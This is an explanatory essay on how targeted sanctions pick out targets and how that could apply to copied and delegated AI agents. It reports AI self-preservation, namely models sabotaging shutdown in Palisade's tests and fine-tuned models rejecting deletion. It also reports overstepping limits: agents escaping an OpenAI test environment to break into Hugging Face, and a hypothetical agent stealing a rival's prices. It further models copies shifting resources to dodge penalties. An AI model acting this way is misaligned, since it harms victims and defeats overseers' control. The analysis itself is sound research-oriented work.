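# Identifying whom to sanction among copied and delegated AI agents

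## How targeted sanctions pick out a target

Targeted sanctions deny money, goods or services to listed people, companies or assets rather than to a whole country. The common forms are asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and bans on trade in one commodity, such as diamonds. An authority, usually a government department or the United Nations Security Council, chooses the targets. It then makes a listing, which officially names a target and gives the identifiers that banks and suppliers should use to recognise it. People who have no part in the dispute, most of them bank staff, must then match the entries on the list to their customers.

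Matching is fairly easy when the target is a general or a shipping company, but harder when it is an AI system. One system can run as thousands of copies, act for many customers at once, and keep its money and computing power in the names of people and companies. Whether an authority could cut off such a system depends on what a listing requires of its target. Three decades of sanctions against humans give a good idea of those requirements.

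### From embargoes to lists

The Security Council imposed economic sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990 and twelve times in the 1990s, according to Drezner's *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011). The early cases of Iraq, Haiti and Yugoslavia hit whole economies, and the results in Iraq turned opinion against such broad sanctions. Iraq's GDP fell by about half, and after five years a family's monthly food cost 250 times as much as before. Drezner cites an estimate of 100,000 to 227,000 excess deaths among young children between August 1991 and March 1998. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, obstructed the weapons inspectors and had considerable success in blaming the UN for the hunger.

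Political scientists had an explanation for why embargoes caused so much suffering and achieved so little. Under an embargo, an authoritarian ruler decides who gets the scarce goods and the profits of smuggling, and he gives them to the people who keep him in office. The embargo does the most harm to those with the least influence over him, and it may even strengthen his hold on power. The alternative was to freeze his supporters' own accounts, stop their travel, and leave everyone else's trade alone. This idea also suited governments that agreed on little else. Russia, China and France could support sanctions that did not threaten their trade, while the United States and Britain wanted to preserve the option of using sanctions. From 1998 Switzerland ran the Interlaken Process, a series of expert meetings on how to make financial sanctions work, and Germany and Sweden followed with their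 own series.

Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001) report in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* that every UN sanction since 1994 had been targeted. No one had shown that targeted sanctions worked better, and their own scoring suggested the opposite. Sanctions with comprehensive effects achieved at least partial success in three of four cases, compared with two of ten for selective sanctions, or two of five when stand-alone arms embargoes were excluded. These samples are tiny, but a decade later Drezner still found no systematic evidence that targeted sanctions won more concessions from their targets. Governments adopted them because they did less harm to bystanders and caused fewer political problems. Those are good reasons, but they don't show how well an authority can find and hold the people it means to sanction.

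### Haiti, where the names came late

Haiti was the first case in which the Council froze the assets of designated individuals and entities. Earlier freezes had covered only governments. The Haiti freeze went badly, and the American record shows in some detail how the targets were named.

The Haitian army drove out the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. Within days President Bush blocked the Haitian government's property in the United States, and a trade ban followed. President Clinton did not freeze the American assets of the coup's private backers, "100 or so wealthy Haitians", until June 1993, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton Imposes New Sanctions on Haiti Junta*. Clinton (1994) reported in his *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* that the United States suspended its sanctions on 31 August 1993 because a settlement seemed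 near, and restored them on 18 October after armed men had kept a UN mission from deploying. A new order of the same date let the Treasury block the property of anyone who obstructed the settlement, took part in the violence or paid for either. The Treasury published 41 names on 1 November. It added 523 army officers on 27 January 1994, and another 27 officers and one civilian on 4 April.

The Treasury seems to have had the legal powers it needed but not the names. American law already barred dealings with every officer of the Haitian military, whether or not a notice named him. But a bank in Miami can do little to apply that rule without a list of officers, and the 523 names came out almost 28 months after the first freeze on the regime's property. Clinton told Congress that more officers would be added as they "are identified by name".

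Anyone who recognised himself in the orders therefore had weeks or months to move his money. Clinton's message gives no figure for assets withdrawn before a listing, but it is reasonable to infer from the dates that some were. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that sanctions are most effective when the target does not expect them, because a target with warning stockpiles goods and shifts its business elsewhere.

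Cortright and colleagues put Haiti among the cases where sanctions had little or no impact. In May 1994 the Council widened the embargo to the whole economy, and military force eventually replaced the sanctions. Slow naming was one fault, and the fuel that kept coming across the Dominican border was another. Nobody can say whether a complete list in October 1991 would have swayed the generals, but it would at least have found more of their money before they moved it.

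### The steps of a listing

As the same record shows, a listing begins with evidence that somebody meets the legal criteria, such as having financed the violence. In the Haitian case, the Treasury worked with the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Much of this evidence stays secret. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, observe that the European Union relies so heavily on intelligence that it often cannot publish its reasons. An official then decides to list the person, which in American terms is a determination that the person is a blocked individual.

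Next the authority has to describe the target so that a stranger can recognise it. A name alone is a poor identifier, because people share names and a name from another alphabet has several spellings. Entries therefore add birth dates, passport numbers and known aliases for a person, and a registration number and address for a company. Once an entry is published, others must act on it. The Treasury issued its notices and then, on 7 April 1994, published a comprehensive list of blocked Haitians in the government's official gazette.

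Banks and suppliers use software to compare their customers and the parties to each payment with the list and flag near matches. A member of staff then decides whether each match is the listed person or somebody with the same name. This screening is a lot of work. Sabatini and Isard cite a Washington Post count of 36,918 sanctions in force in April 2024 across the United States, the European Union and four other countries, with targets ranging from single people to whole sectors.

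When a match holds, the bank freezes the target's money, which the target still owns but cannot use. In the Haitian programme, the freeze covered all property in the United States or in the hands of Americans and their overseas branches, and debtors could pay what they owed only into a blocked account. Many programmes extend the freeze to companies that the target owns or controls. A person who thinks the authority has the wrong person can contest the listing, sometimes in court. Penalties for breaching the freeze fall on intermediaries. The Treasury could not reach the generals in Port-au-Prince, but over about half a year it collected 35 penalties, totalling a little over $146,000, from American businesses and individuals. American Airlines paid a significant one for handing taxes and fees directly to the regime.

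### How often it works

*Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), the work of more than forty scholars and officials in the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, is the most careful attempt to measure the results of targeted sanctions. The Consortium divided each country's case into episodes, periods in which purposes, targets and context stayed the same, for a total of 56. It did this because sanctions on one country can change too much to count as a single case. UN sanctions on Somalia had run for twenty years, and in that time their purpose had changed and the original targets had ceased to matter.

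The researchers also identified the purposes of each episode. Sanctions may aim to coerce the target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by cutting off money, arms or expertise or making them more expensive, or to signal that it has broken an international norm. Researchers scored the outcome for each purpose from 1 to 5, and separately scored how much the UN sanctions had contributed, from 0 to 5. An episode counted as effective only if the outcome scored 4 or 5 and the contribution scored at least 3, which means that the sanctions had reinforced other measures. The contribution score matters because other measures were always present, including negotiations in over 90 percent of episodes and military force in 55 percent.

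| Purpose | Effective (2012) | Mixed (2012) | Not effective (2012) | Effective (later figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 26% | 62% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 15% | 43% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 32% | 25% | 27% |

The later figures come from Biersteker, who co-directed the Consortium, and van Bergeijk. They deserve more trust, since the 2012 report called its analysis preliminary. The finished database covers 63 episodes, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Both sets of figures rest on what the Consortium called "thousands of semi-subjective judgments". In both sets, sanctions succeed roughly three times as often at denying a target resources as at changing its behaviour.

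The few episodes in which sanctions coerced their targets tended to be those in which the Council named the targets at once and imposed individual sanctions without delay. Where coercion failed, the Council more often named targets late, and targets more often disguised their identities. The Consortium warns that these are correlations. A Council that agrees on names in the first week probably agrees on much else, and that broader agreement may be why coercion succeeded.

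Sabatini and Isard report a much more favorable figure. Of 858 sanctions between 1950 and 2023 that aimed to promote human rights or democracy or to weaken a regime, they count 436 successes, 113 failures and 309 still running. That is a success rate of about four in five among those that had ended. But the sanctioning countries judged success themselves, and the data mostly cover sanctions on governments and economic sectors, so the figure is weak evidence about listings of named persons. Sabatini and Isard are more pessimistic about those listings, which often have no clear goal beyond punishment and no clear way off the list, so a freeze can outlast the conduct that led to it.

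### What a listing needs from its target

Four conditions run through all of this, and human targets meet them so routinely that sanctions officials seldom have to think about them.

The target has to stay the same over time. Weeks or months pass between the act, the decision and the freeze, and the general whose assets the bank freezes in April must be the one who gave the order in October. A person remains the same target because they keep the same body. A company is a less stable target because its owner can close it and found another.

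A sanctions listing has to include an identifier that is hard to change. A birth date works because faking one requires forged papers and some risk. A ship's flag and appearance are easy to change, and the Consortium lists reflagging and disguise among the usual methods of evasion. The ship's registration number, which stays with the hull through every sale, is much harder to change.

The target must have property that someone under the sanctioning authority's jurisdiction holds or handles. Biersteker and van Bergeijk make a similar point about trade, that a sanction will fail against a country with which the sanctioning country hardly traded. Freezing an account fails for the same reason if the owner has already emptied it.

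If a sanction is meant to change the target's conduct, the target also has to be able to tell why it was sanctioned. It must connect the loss with the act and believe that stopping will end the loss. A sanction meant only to constrain the target can work without this understanding, since a bankrupt militia buys fewer rifles whether or not it knows why it was sanctioned.

### Eighteen copies and a hired model

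Suppose a small freight broker opens an account with an AI company and sets the company's system to work winning haulage contracts. The underlying *model* is a trained AI system fixed by its *weights*, a file of numbers, and whoever holds that file can run the model. The AI company keeps the file, runs the model on its own servers and sells access through accounts, which makes it a *vendor*. The broker is the *operator* because it deploys the system and holds the account. An *instance* is a running copy of the model with its own task, context and memory. An *agent* is one or more instances, equipped with tools and instructions, that pursue a goal by acting in the world.

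A broker's AI agent has too much work for one instance, so it starts seventeen copies of itself. It also delegates writing to customers to a second company's model. A few days later, one of the eighteen instances breaks into a rival's booking system and copies its prices. An authority that wants to cut off the culprit must decide what to name on its sanctions list.

Naming the model would be a mistake, since the listing would also cover thousands of the vendor's other customers who run the same weights for their own purposes. The weights file is also a weak identifier once it leaves the vendor's hands, because anyone who has it can change a few of the numbers and produce a file that behaves much the same but no longer matches the listed one.

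Naming the instance fails because a target must remain identifiable as the same one over time. An instance may exist for only a few minutes, and in 1993 the Treasury took two weeks to go from an order to its first 41 names. The label the vendor's computers gave the instance is also easy to replace. Copying adds a problem that human targets do not pose. Eighteen instances began alike and then diverged, and it is unclear whether the other seventeen are accomplices, bystanders or the same offender.

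The agent as a whole may be the right target, but it is hard for the authority to name because the hired model runs on a second vendor's servers, and each vendor sees only half of the agent's activity. The agent could also drop the first model, pass its notes and instructions to the second, and continue operating. Only its goal and memory would remain through that change, and sanctions lists have no field for recording either.

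The agent owns no assets in its own name. Its money is in the broker's bank account, and its computing time belongs to accounts at the two vendors. A bank could not match a freeze on "the agent" to any account, but a freeze on the broker would work at once, provided the broker is a real business and not a name somebody has borrowed.

The agent is also unlikely to learn anything from the sanction. If the vendors close the accounts, all the instances stop together, so the one that broke in learns nothing. New instances that the broker starts elsewhere will have a record of the episode only if somebody wrote it into the memory they receive, since running a model does not ordinarily change its weights. This removes most of what coercion relies on, but the sanction can still constrain the agent, because an agent cannot act without computing time.

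The broker itself meets all four conditions. It is a registered company with a bank account, and it can work out why the account is frozen. Legal scholars use *thin identity* to mean the link from an AI's act to an answerable human or company like this one. They use *thick identity* to mean the sorting of AI instances into lasting agents, each with one coherent set of goals. Existing sanctions practice can use thin identity with little change, but it has no ready way to use thick identity.

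Sanctions lists can include things as well as persons. The American list for Iraq in the 1990s had a separate appendix for merchant ships. A ship is a practical target because an inspector can find it in port and its owner will notice if it does not return. As of October 2026, no government is known to have listed an AI system itself.

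## Choosing the target: the human, the AI, or a group of copies

After the break-in at the rival's booking system, an authority could sanction the freight broker, the broker's AI agent, or both. Legal scholars were debating this choice before such agents existed. Much of the debate is about whether imposing a loss on an AI system would change what it does. If the authority sanctions the AI, it must also decide which copies to include.

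### The case for sanctioning only people and companies

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the law does not hold AI systems responsible, so the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when machines do good or harm. Ryan Calo wrote that year that people gain little, and arguably lose a lot, by pretending that robots have anything like intent. Two 2025 works apply this view to AI agents. Maarten Herbosch argued that agents still needed so much human consultation that there was little reason to make them legal persons. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argued that technical and commercial infrastructure already restrains agents, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite all four works to argue against them.

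Sanctions officials have their own reasons to favor the humans-only view. They can freeze the broker's money, but the agent has none. The broker also makes many of the decisions that affect the agent's conduct. It chooses the model, writes the instructions, decides which systems the agent may access, and can shut the agent down. If sanctions make careless deployment expensive, brokers will probably take more care, and nobody has to work out what goes on inside a model.

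People might also use an AI as a scapegoat. An operator who wanted a rival's prices could give an agent a little money, have it steal them and leave it to take the punishment. In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) answers that the law can hold both the AI and the human responsible, so that neither escapes. She also rejects the claim that an AI cannot answer to the law because it lacks consciousness or free will, because law is a human construction and lawmakers can attach responsibility where they find it useful. Sanctions lists, for example, already include ships, which also lack free will.

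### The case for sanctioning the AI as well

Arbel and colleagues agree that humans should pay when they ordered the harm or could reasonably have prevented it. Their first objection is the practical one that the operator may live abroad, be dead or insolvent, or be very hard to find.

Choosing whom to sanction is harder when the operator is present, solvent and careful. Arbel and colleagues compare this case to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law can punish Wal-Mart if a manager ordered the killing or failed to vet the man, but a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would be perverse. The employee knows his own plans and can easily drop them, while the company cannot read minds or watch everybody all day. An AI agent's relationship to its operator is similar. Its goals come from training examples, rewards, the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request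 and whatever it encounters during the task, and no single person controls or sees all of these. An operator who checked every step would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

In their opening story, set in 2030, a home user taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to her door because something in the swarm used a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can trace the copy identified in the logs. The user would learn very little from a heavy penalty, except perhaps to refuse such offers.

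Even if a penalty cannot make operators take better precautions, it can still lead them to use agents less. An authority may want fewer of a certain kind of agent in use if that kind does damage no operator can prevent. But the penalty also discourages people whose agents would have done no harm.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law needs both thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties AI agents' actions to people, much as a bank's checks on new customers tie payments to people. Thick identity would let the law penalize the AI agent that did wrong. They would create it by law, through companies that humans own and AI systems run.

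O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that AI agents should have legal duties, with or without rights. This matters even if only humans are to be held liable, because an employer is usually liable for an employee's act only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI has no legal duties to breach. Courts could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but they would soon run out of comparisons, since no human copies himself and delegates work to the copies. Waltermann describes the gap that the lack of AI duties leaves in German contract law, where an operator that can show it broke no obligation of its own owes nothing and the other party bears the loss.

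An authority writing a sanctions order can target the people who fund an AI agent more easily than a court can. The October 1993 US order on Haiti covered people who had only paid for the violence. A similar order could cover anyone who pays for the computing time of an agent that breaks into other people's systems, and the authority would not need to claim that the agent had broken a law.

### What models do when the penalty changes

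The argument for sanctioning the AI assumes that the AI responds to incentives. Arbel and colleagues defend this assumption mainly by appealing to how goal-directed systems behave. They argue that an agent tries another route when one is blocked, so it should also avoid a route where it expects to lose resources. They also built an online simulation in which doubters can change the legal incentives and watch what a model does.

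*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with twelve models. Each model acted as a simulated company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. Suppliers without an environmental certificate charged from $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery, while the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. The model's instructions mentioned a state regulation in firm, neutral or permissive wording, and in some runs also a fine and the chance of an audit. Breaking the rule saved money on average when the fine was $2,400 and an audit was "unlikely", but not when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was "likely".

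The table gives the share of runs in which six of the twelve models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine | Firm rule, small fine | Neutral notice, no fine | Optional rule, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 71% |
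| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Under a firm rule with no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a small fine lowered compliance in seven of them. Only three fell by more than 20 points, and the smaller drops could be chance because each setting had at most 25 runs. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. More models showed the same effect under the neutral wording. With the small fine, Kimi K2.5 dropped from 93% to 40% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 60% to 8%.

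Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres began fining them, because they had started to treat the fine as a price. For some models, then, a weak penalty is worse than a plain prohibition. American businesses and individuals paid about $4,200 on average for each penalty in the Haiti programme, and a model that weighs fines against savings could easily treat a sum like that as a cost of doing business.

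News of enforcement raised compliance more than the small fine did. Telling the models that a peer company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%, but hardly changed GLM's. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline under the neutral wording with the small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less.

The fine in this experiment falls on the company, though, and the model loses nothing. The results therefore show that a penalty on a human principal can change an AI's conduct if someone tells the AI about it. This supports the case for sanctioning only humans, as does the variation between models, since the operator chooses which model to use. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% under identical conditions. A standing instruction to obey the law whatever the user asks raised Grok's compliance under pressure by 76 points on average,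 but GLM's by only 7. However, neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions predicted which models would comply, so even a careful operator would have had no good way of knowing without a test like this one.

*Law in Silico* (2025) is weaker evidence. In its simulations, Qwen2.5-72B played people in several countries, and the rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the perceived punishment rose. This suggests that the model has learned how people are supposed to react to punishment, but it is little evidence of how the model would react to being punished itself.

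None of these experiments took anything away from an AI, so they don't show that an agent behaves better after losing its own computing time. The agent would also need some record of the loss to respond to it. The evidence for telling agents about serious penalties on their operators is much stronger than the evidence for penalising the agents.

### Anna and Betty

If the authority still wants to deter the AI directly, perhaps because the operator has vanished, it has to make sure that the penalty falls on whichever entity committed the offense. Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong.

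If Betty does not care what happens to her twin Anna, the court can fine Anna, lecture her or lock her up, and Betty will carry on as before. If the twins are instead so devoted that each is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and sign her property over to Betty before the court can take it. The court should therefore treat indifferent twins as two people and punish only the guilty one, but treat devoted twins as one person and punish both.

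A Brazilian court faced a similar problem in a paternity dispute between identical twin brothers. A DNA test could not show which brother was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. The court could do this without knowing whether the brothers were protecting each other. If they were not, one of them was paying for his brother's child through no fault of his own.

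For an authority that wants to deter, then, whether two copies with identical weights are one target or two depends on their goals. The difference can be subtle, because some goals are met only if the one who holds them does the thing personally. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when her friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI trained to be helpful might want the user to get help from anyone, or might want to give the help itself. Copies with the first goal resemble the devoted twins, while copies with the second have no reason to care how the others fare.

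### Which copies to count together

How we count AI agents depends on why we are counting them, much as it does with aspens. One grove in Utah has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. A forester would count each trunk when selling timber but treat the grove as one plant when worried about a root disease.

If the authority only wants to constrain an agent, it should treat everything that draws on the same money and computing time as one target. The broker's eighteen instances run on one account, so closing it stops them all whether or not they share a goal. Thick identity matters much less here. Sanctions on humans have succeeded about three times as often at constraining their targets as at coercing them, so an authority gives up less than it might expect by settling for constraint.

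Coercion works only on a target that would notice the loss and change its behavior. The smallest possible target is a single instance, but penalizing one works only if it acts to protect its own budget or continued operation. Many instances also end too soon for a penalty to affect what they do.

A task thread is the running record of one job or conversation. It can continue on another machine, since a single conversation may pass between chips in several data centres. The thread contains the user's request and the agent's notes, which include much of what the agent is trying to do, so it may match a goal better than the instance does. The philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) approaches the same problem from the user's side. Arbel and colleagues cite it when they ask whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goal.

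A swarm is a set of instances that divide one job between them. For a commercial agent like the broker's, the swarm looks like the best target, because its instances share instructions and often a memory. But a swarm may include models hired from other companies, and the hired model in the freight example wrote emails to customers and took no part in the break-in.

The next candidate is the model, meaning every copy of the same weights, whoever runs it. The model would be the right target if training had given the weights goals that persist under any task a user sets. Some companies and lawmakers already write as if the model were the unit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, partly because models might try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this promise can work only if the goals belong to the weights and not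 to an instance or a swarm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to assess whether a model might evade their control, but it gives no rule for attributing an evasion when millions of instances of the model are running.

The widest candidate is the model family, which also includes modified versions and successors. Further training can change a model's goals, so members of a family may have less in common than their names suggest. Penalising the whole family would also hurt more uninvolved people than penalising any narrower target.

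### An illustration with ten copies

An invented example illustrates the consequences of miscounting agents. Ten copies of a model each hold 100 units of computing time. One violation gains 60 units, and the authority detects 80% of violations. A copy "cares" about a loss if it acts to avoid it, regardless of what internal states it has, if any.

Suppose the authority seizes everything the culprit holds. A copy that cares only about itself will leave the rival's booking system alone, because it expects to gain 60 units from the violation but has an 80% chance of losing its 100 units, an expected loss of 80. But if the ten copies share their goals, they can move one copy's resources to the other nine and have that copy commit the violation. The authority will still find the culprit 80% of the time, but there will be nothing to seize.

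Suppose instead that the authority takes 10% from every copy. The ten copies hold 1,000 units in total, however they divide them, so the group expects to lose 80 units and is deterred. A copy that cares only about itself would lose 10 units if caught, or 8 on average, which is too little to deter it. If it is caught, the nine copies that did nothing lose 90 units between them. To deter such a copy with an equal levy, the authority would have to take more than 75% from every copy.

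| Penalty | Expected loss to a copy that cares only for itself | Expected loss to a group that shares its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Seize all that the culprit holds | 80 (deterred) | 0 (not deterred) |
| Take 10% from every copy | 8 (not deterred) | 80 (deterred) |
| Seize all from the culprit and 10% from the rest | 80 (deterred) | 80 (deterred) |

Real copies might fall somewhere in between. Let *w* be the weight that a copy gives to a unit lost by another copy, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as losing it itself). Under the 10% levy, the culprit expects a loss of 0.8 × (10 + 90*w*), or 8 + 72*w*, which exceeds the gain of 60 only when *w* is above about 0.72. Under seizure, the culprit can give its 100 units to another copy beforehand. To the culprit, the gift costs 100 × (1 − *w*), which is less than the gain of 60 when *w* is above 0.4. So neither penalty deters copies whose *w* is between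 0.4 and about 0.72.

The combined penalty in the last row deters at every value of *w*. A culprit that keeps its resources expects to lose at least 80. If it gives them away first, it loses 100 − 20*w* from the gift and the levy on the others combined, which is never below 80. An authority could therefore deter copies without knowing how they regard one another, but each time it caught one, it would have to take resources from nine others that may be innocent.

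In practice those nine copies work for somebody, perhaps nine other freight brokers who rent the same model and have never heard of the first. The arithmetic also assumes that the authority knows about all ten copies and never picks the wrong culprit. Mistaken punishment would weaken the deterrent further.

### Whether models treat copies as themselves

The right penalty depends on *w*, and the early evidence about it came from shutdown tests. In July 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more.

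Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. That conclusion seems too strong to rest on one sentence in a prompt. The sentence included both the claim that no other copy existed and the claim that the model was about to end for good, and either could account for the change. In a better test, the prompt would state in some runs that the model was the only copy and in others that a thousand more were running elsewhere.

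The shutdown results also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews Palisade's fuller study of thirteen models, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions on how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

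The resistance also disappeared when the DeepMind team explained that the model was being shut down so a more capable system could replace it. A system trying to preserve itself should have resisted harder when given that reason. Thorstad concludes that the study is not strong evidence of resistance where the request and the reasons for it are clear. All the models he names from the study date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the figures are now historical.

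Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, test the question of copies more directly. They lightly fine-tuned each of five open-weight models to produce versions with different ideas of what "I" refers to. One version learned that it is its weights, and others that they are the running instance, the model family, the goal or a set of preferences. The researchers trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers, and used a second model to check that these contained only statements about identity, with no wishes or value judgments.

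The researchers then gave each version written scenarios. In one, a second deployment has the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and the model is asked whether that deployment is itself. In another, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated model.

| Version | Calls the identical copy itself | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over |
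|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| "I am my weights" | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| "I am my model family" | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| "I am my goal" | 80% | 95% | 52% |

The unmodified models almost never described the copy as themselves, and they accepted replacement by a stranger slightly more often than by a copy. In these answers, they look more like the indifferent twins than the devoted ones. However, they approved a needless extra copy of themselves in 15% of answers and never approved a needless copy of an unrelated model, which is a small sign in the other direction.

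The trained version that identified with its weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of them, but it accepted its own shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical copy would carry on the work. The version that identified with its goal accepted shutdown in 95% of answers in the same situation. Going by these answers, an authority that seized the computing time of one such copy would take something the copy would give up anyway. The version that identified with the running instance never described the copy as itself, and it became 52 percentage points more likely to reject the termination of its own process, so seizing computing time from the culprit would suit that version far better.

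The models chose between labelled options in short written scenarios, with no computing time at stake, and may act differently during a real job. Even so, a modest amount of training moved the boundary of the "self" a long way, so two models with nearly identical weights could require opposite penalties. A vendor might also move the boundary unintentionally during ordinary training, and a finding about one release may not hold for the next. Hao and Ho also report that the versions that can identify with more than one copy tend to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when given control over it.

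An AI's concern might also extend beyond its copies. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups recent findings on preservation behaviour into three stages. In the third, models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. If that behaviour turned out to be common, even the model family would be too narrow a unit for deterrence.

### Why the count is hard to make

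Even if an authority accepts that goals mark the boundary of an agent, it still has to find that boundary in a particular case. Arbel and colleagues name six difficulties in doing this, two of which concern groups. In a swarm, it is very hard to tell where one bundle of aims ends and the next begins, so the broker's eighteen instances could be one agent or eighteen. Models from different companies also work together smoothly, so a group with a single goal may have members with different weights, vendors and safety training.

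Time causes two more problems. First, an agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new memory, until nothing of the original is left, as in the ship of Theseus problem. A sanctions officer who listed the agent in January would have to decide in June whether the entry still applied to anything. Second, some agents exist only for a single task, and a rule that suits an agent running for years will not suit them.

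Someone who copies an AI agent can copy the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies each carry a different part of the original's memory, an authority has no better reason to treat one as the offender than the other, a problem with no close human parallel. It could treat both as the original, as the Brazilian court did with the brothers, but the number of copies has no natural limit.

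The sixth difficulty is that even someone with access to a model's weights can't reliably read its goals from them, so an investigator has to infer goals from behaviour. Two instances may behave alike for different reasons, or differently in pursuit of the same goal.

The rules that companies publish for their models offer little help in choosing the target. Hao and Ho found that OpenAI's document defines the assistant only as the participant with whom the user interacts. Anthropic's describes Claude as a character produced by a network that can also produce other characters, and leaves open how the character and the network are related. Courts have not settled the question either. According to O'Keefe, the law may still need a doctrine for deciding when several instances of the same or similar models count as a single actor.

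If the broker in the freight example turned out to be a borrowed name, an authority could still cut off the computing time, but it would have to guess which copies, if any, the loss would deter.

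## Tracing a harmful act to the account behind it

An authority can cut off an agent's computing time only if it knows which account pays for it. The rival in the freight example has good evidence of the break-in. Its server logs show when the requests arrived, which network addresses they came from and which prices they copied. But an address may lead only to a rented server or a stranger's hijacked computer, and the logs don't include the vendor or the account. The vendor records the account, the time, and the model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot see what the agent then did on the internet. The break-in involved only a few hundred model calls among millions, and nobody has told the vendor which ones to check.

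*Attribution* means tracing an observed act to the session, account and operator that produced it. A session is a run of model calls that the vendor logs together, such as one conversation or one job. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the split between the victim's records and the vendor's an attribution gap. Human hackers leave the same gap, and investigators can close it by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Each incident needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. A sanctions authority has less reason to worry about volume, because it can choose its cases and takes weeks over each one, but the vendor may have deleted the logs by then.

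Watermarks and fingerprints, two better-known ways of identifying AI output, can point to a model but not to the customer using it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in the text it writes, and a fingerprint is a set of distinctive answers that reveals which model is replying. Thousands of customers may be using that model at the same moment, and only the vendor's records link a session to a customer. Anyone asking the vendor for help therefore has to describe something it can look up in those records.

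### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face contained the attack and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Its reconstruction of the agent's actions covered more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the company could not tell which model had powered the agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

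The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test environment where the company was measuring its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI later published a technical report describing how the two companies connected the attack to these agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its own network. Staff linked this activity to an ExploitGym run, but nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face.

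On 20 July OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had found Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and another intruder could have done the same. Together with the server name and the storage account, they were convincing, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

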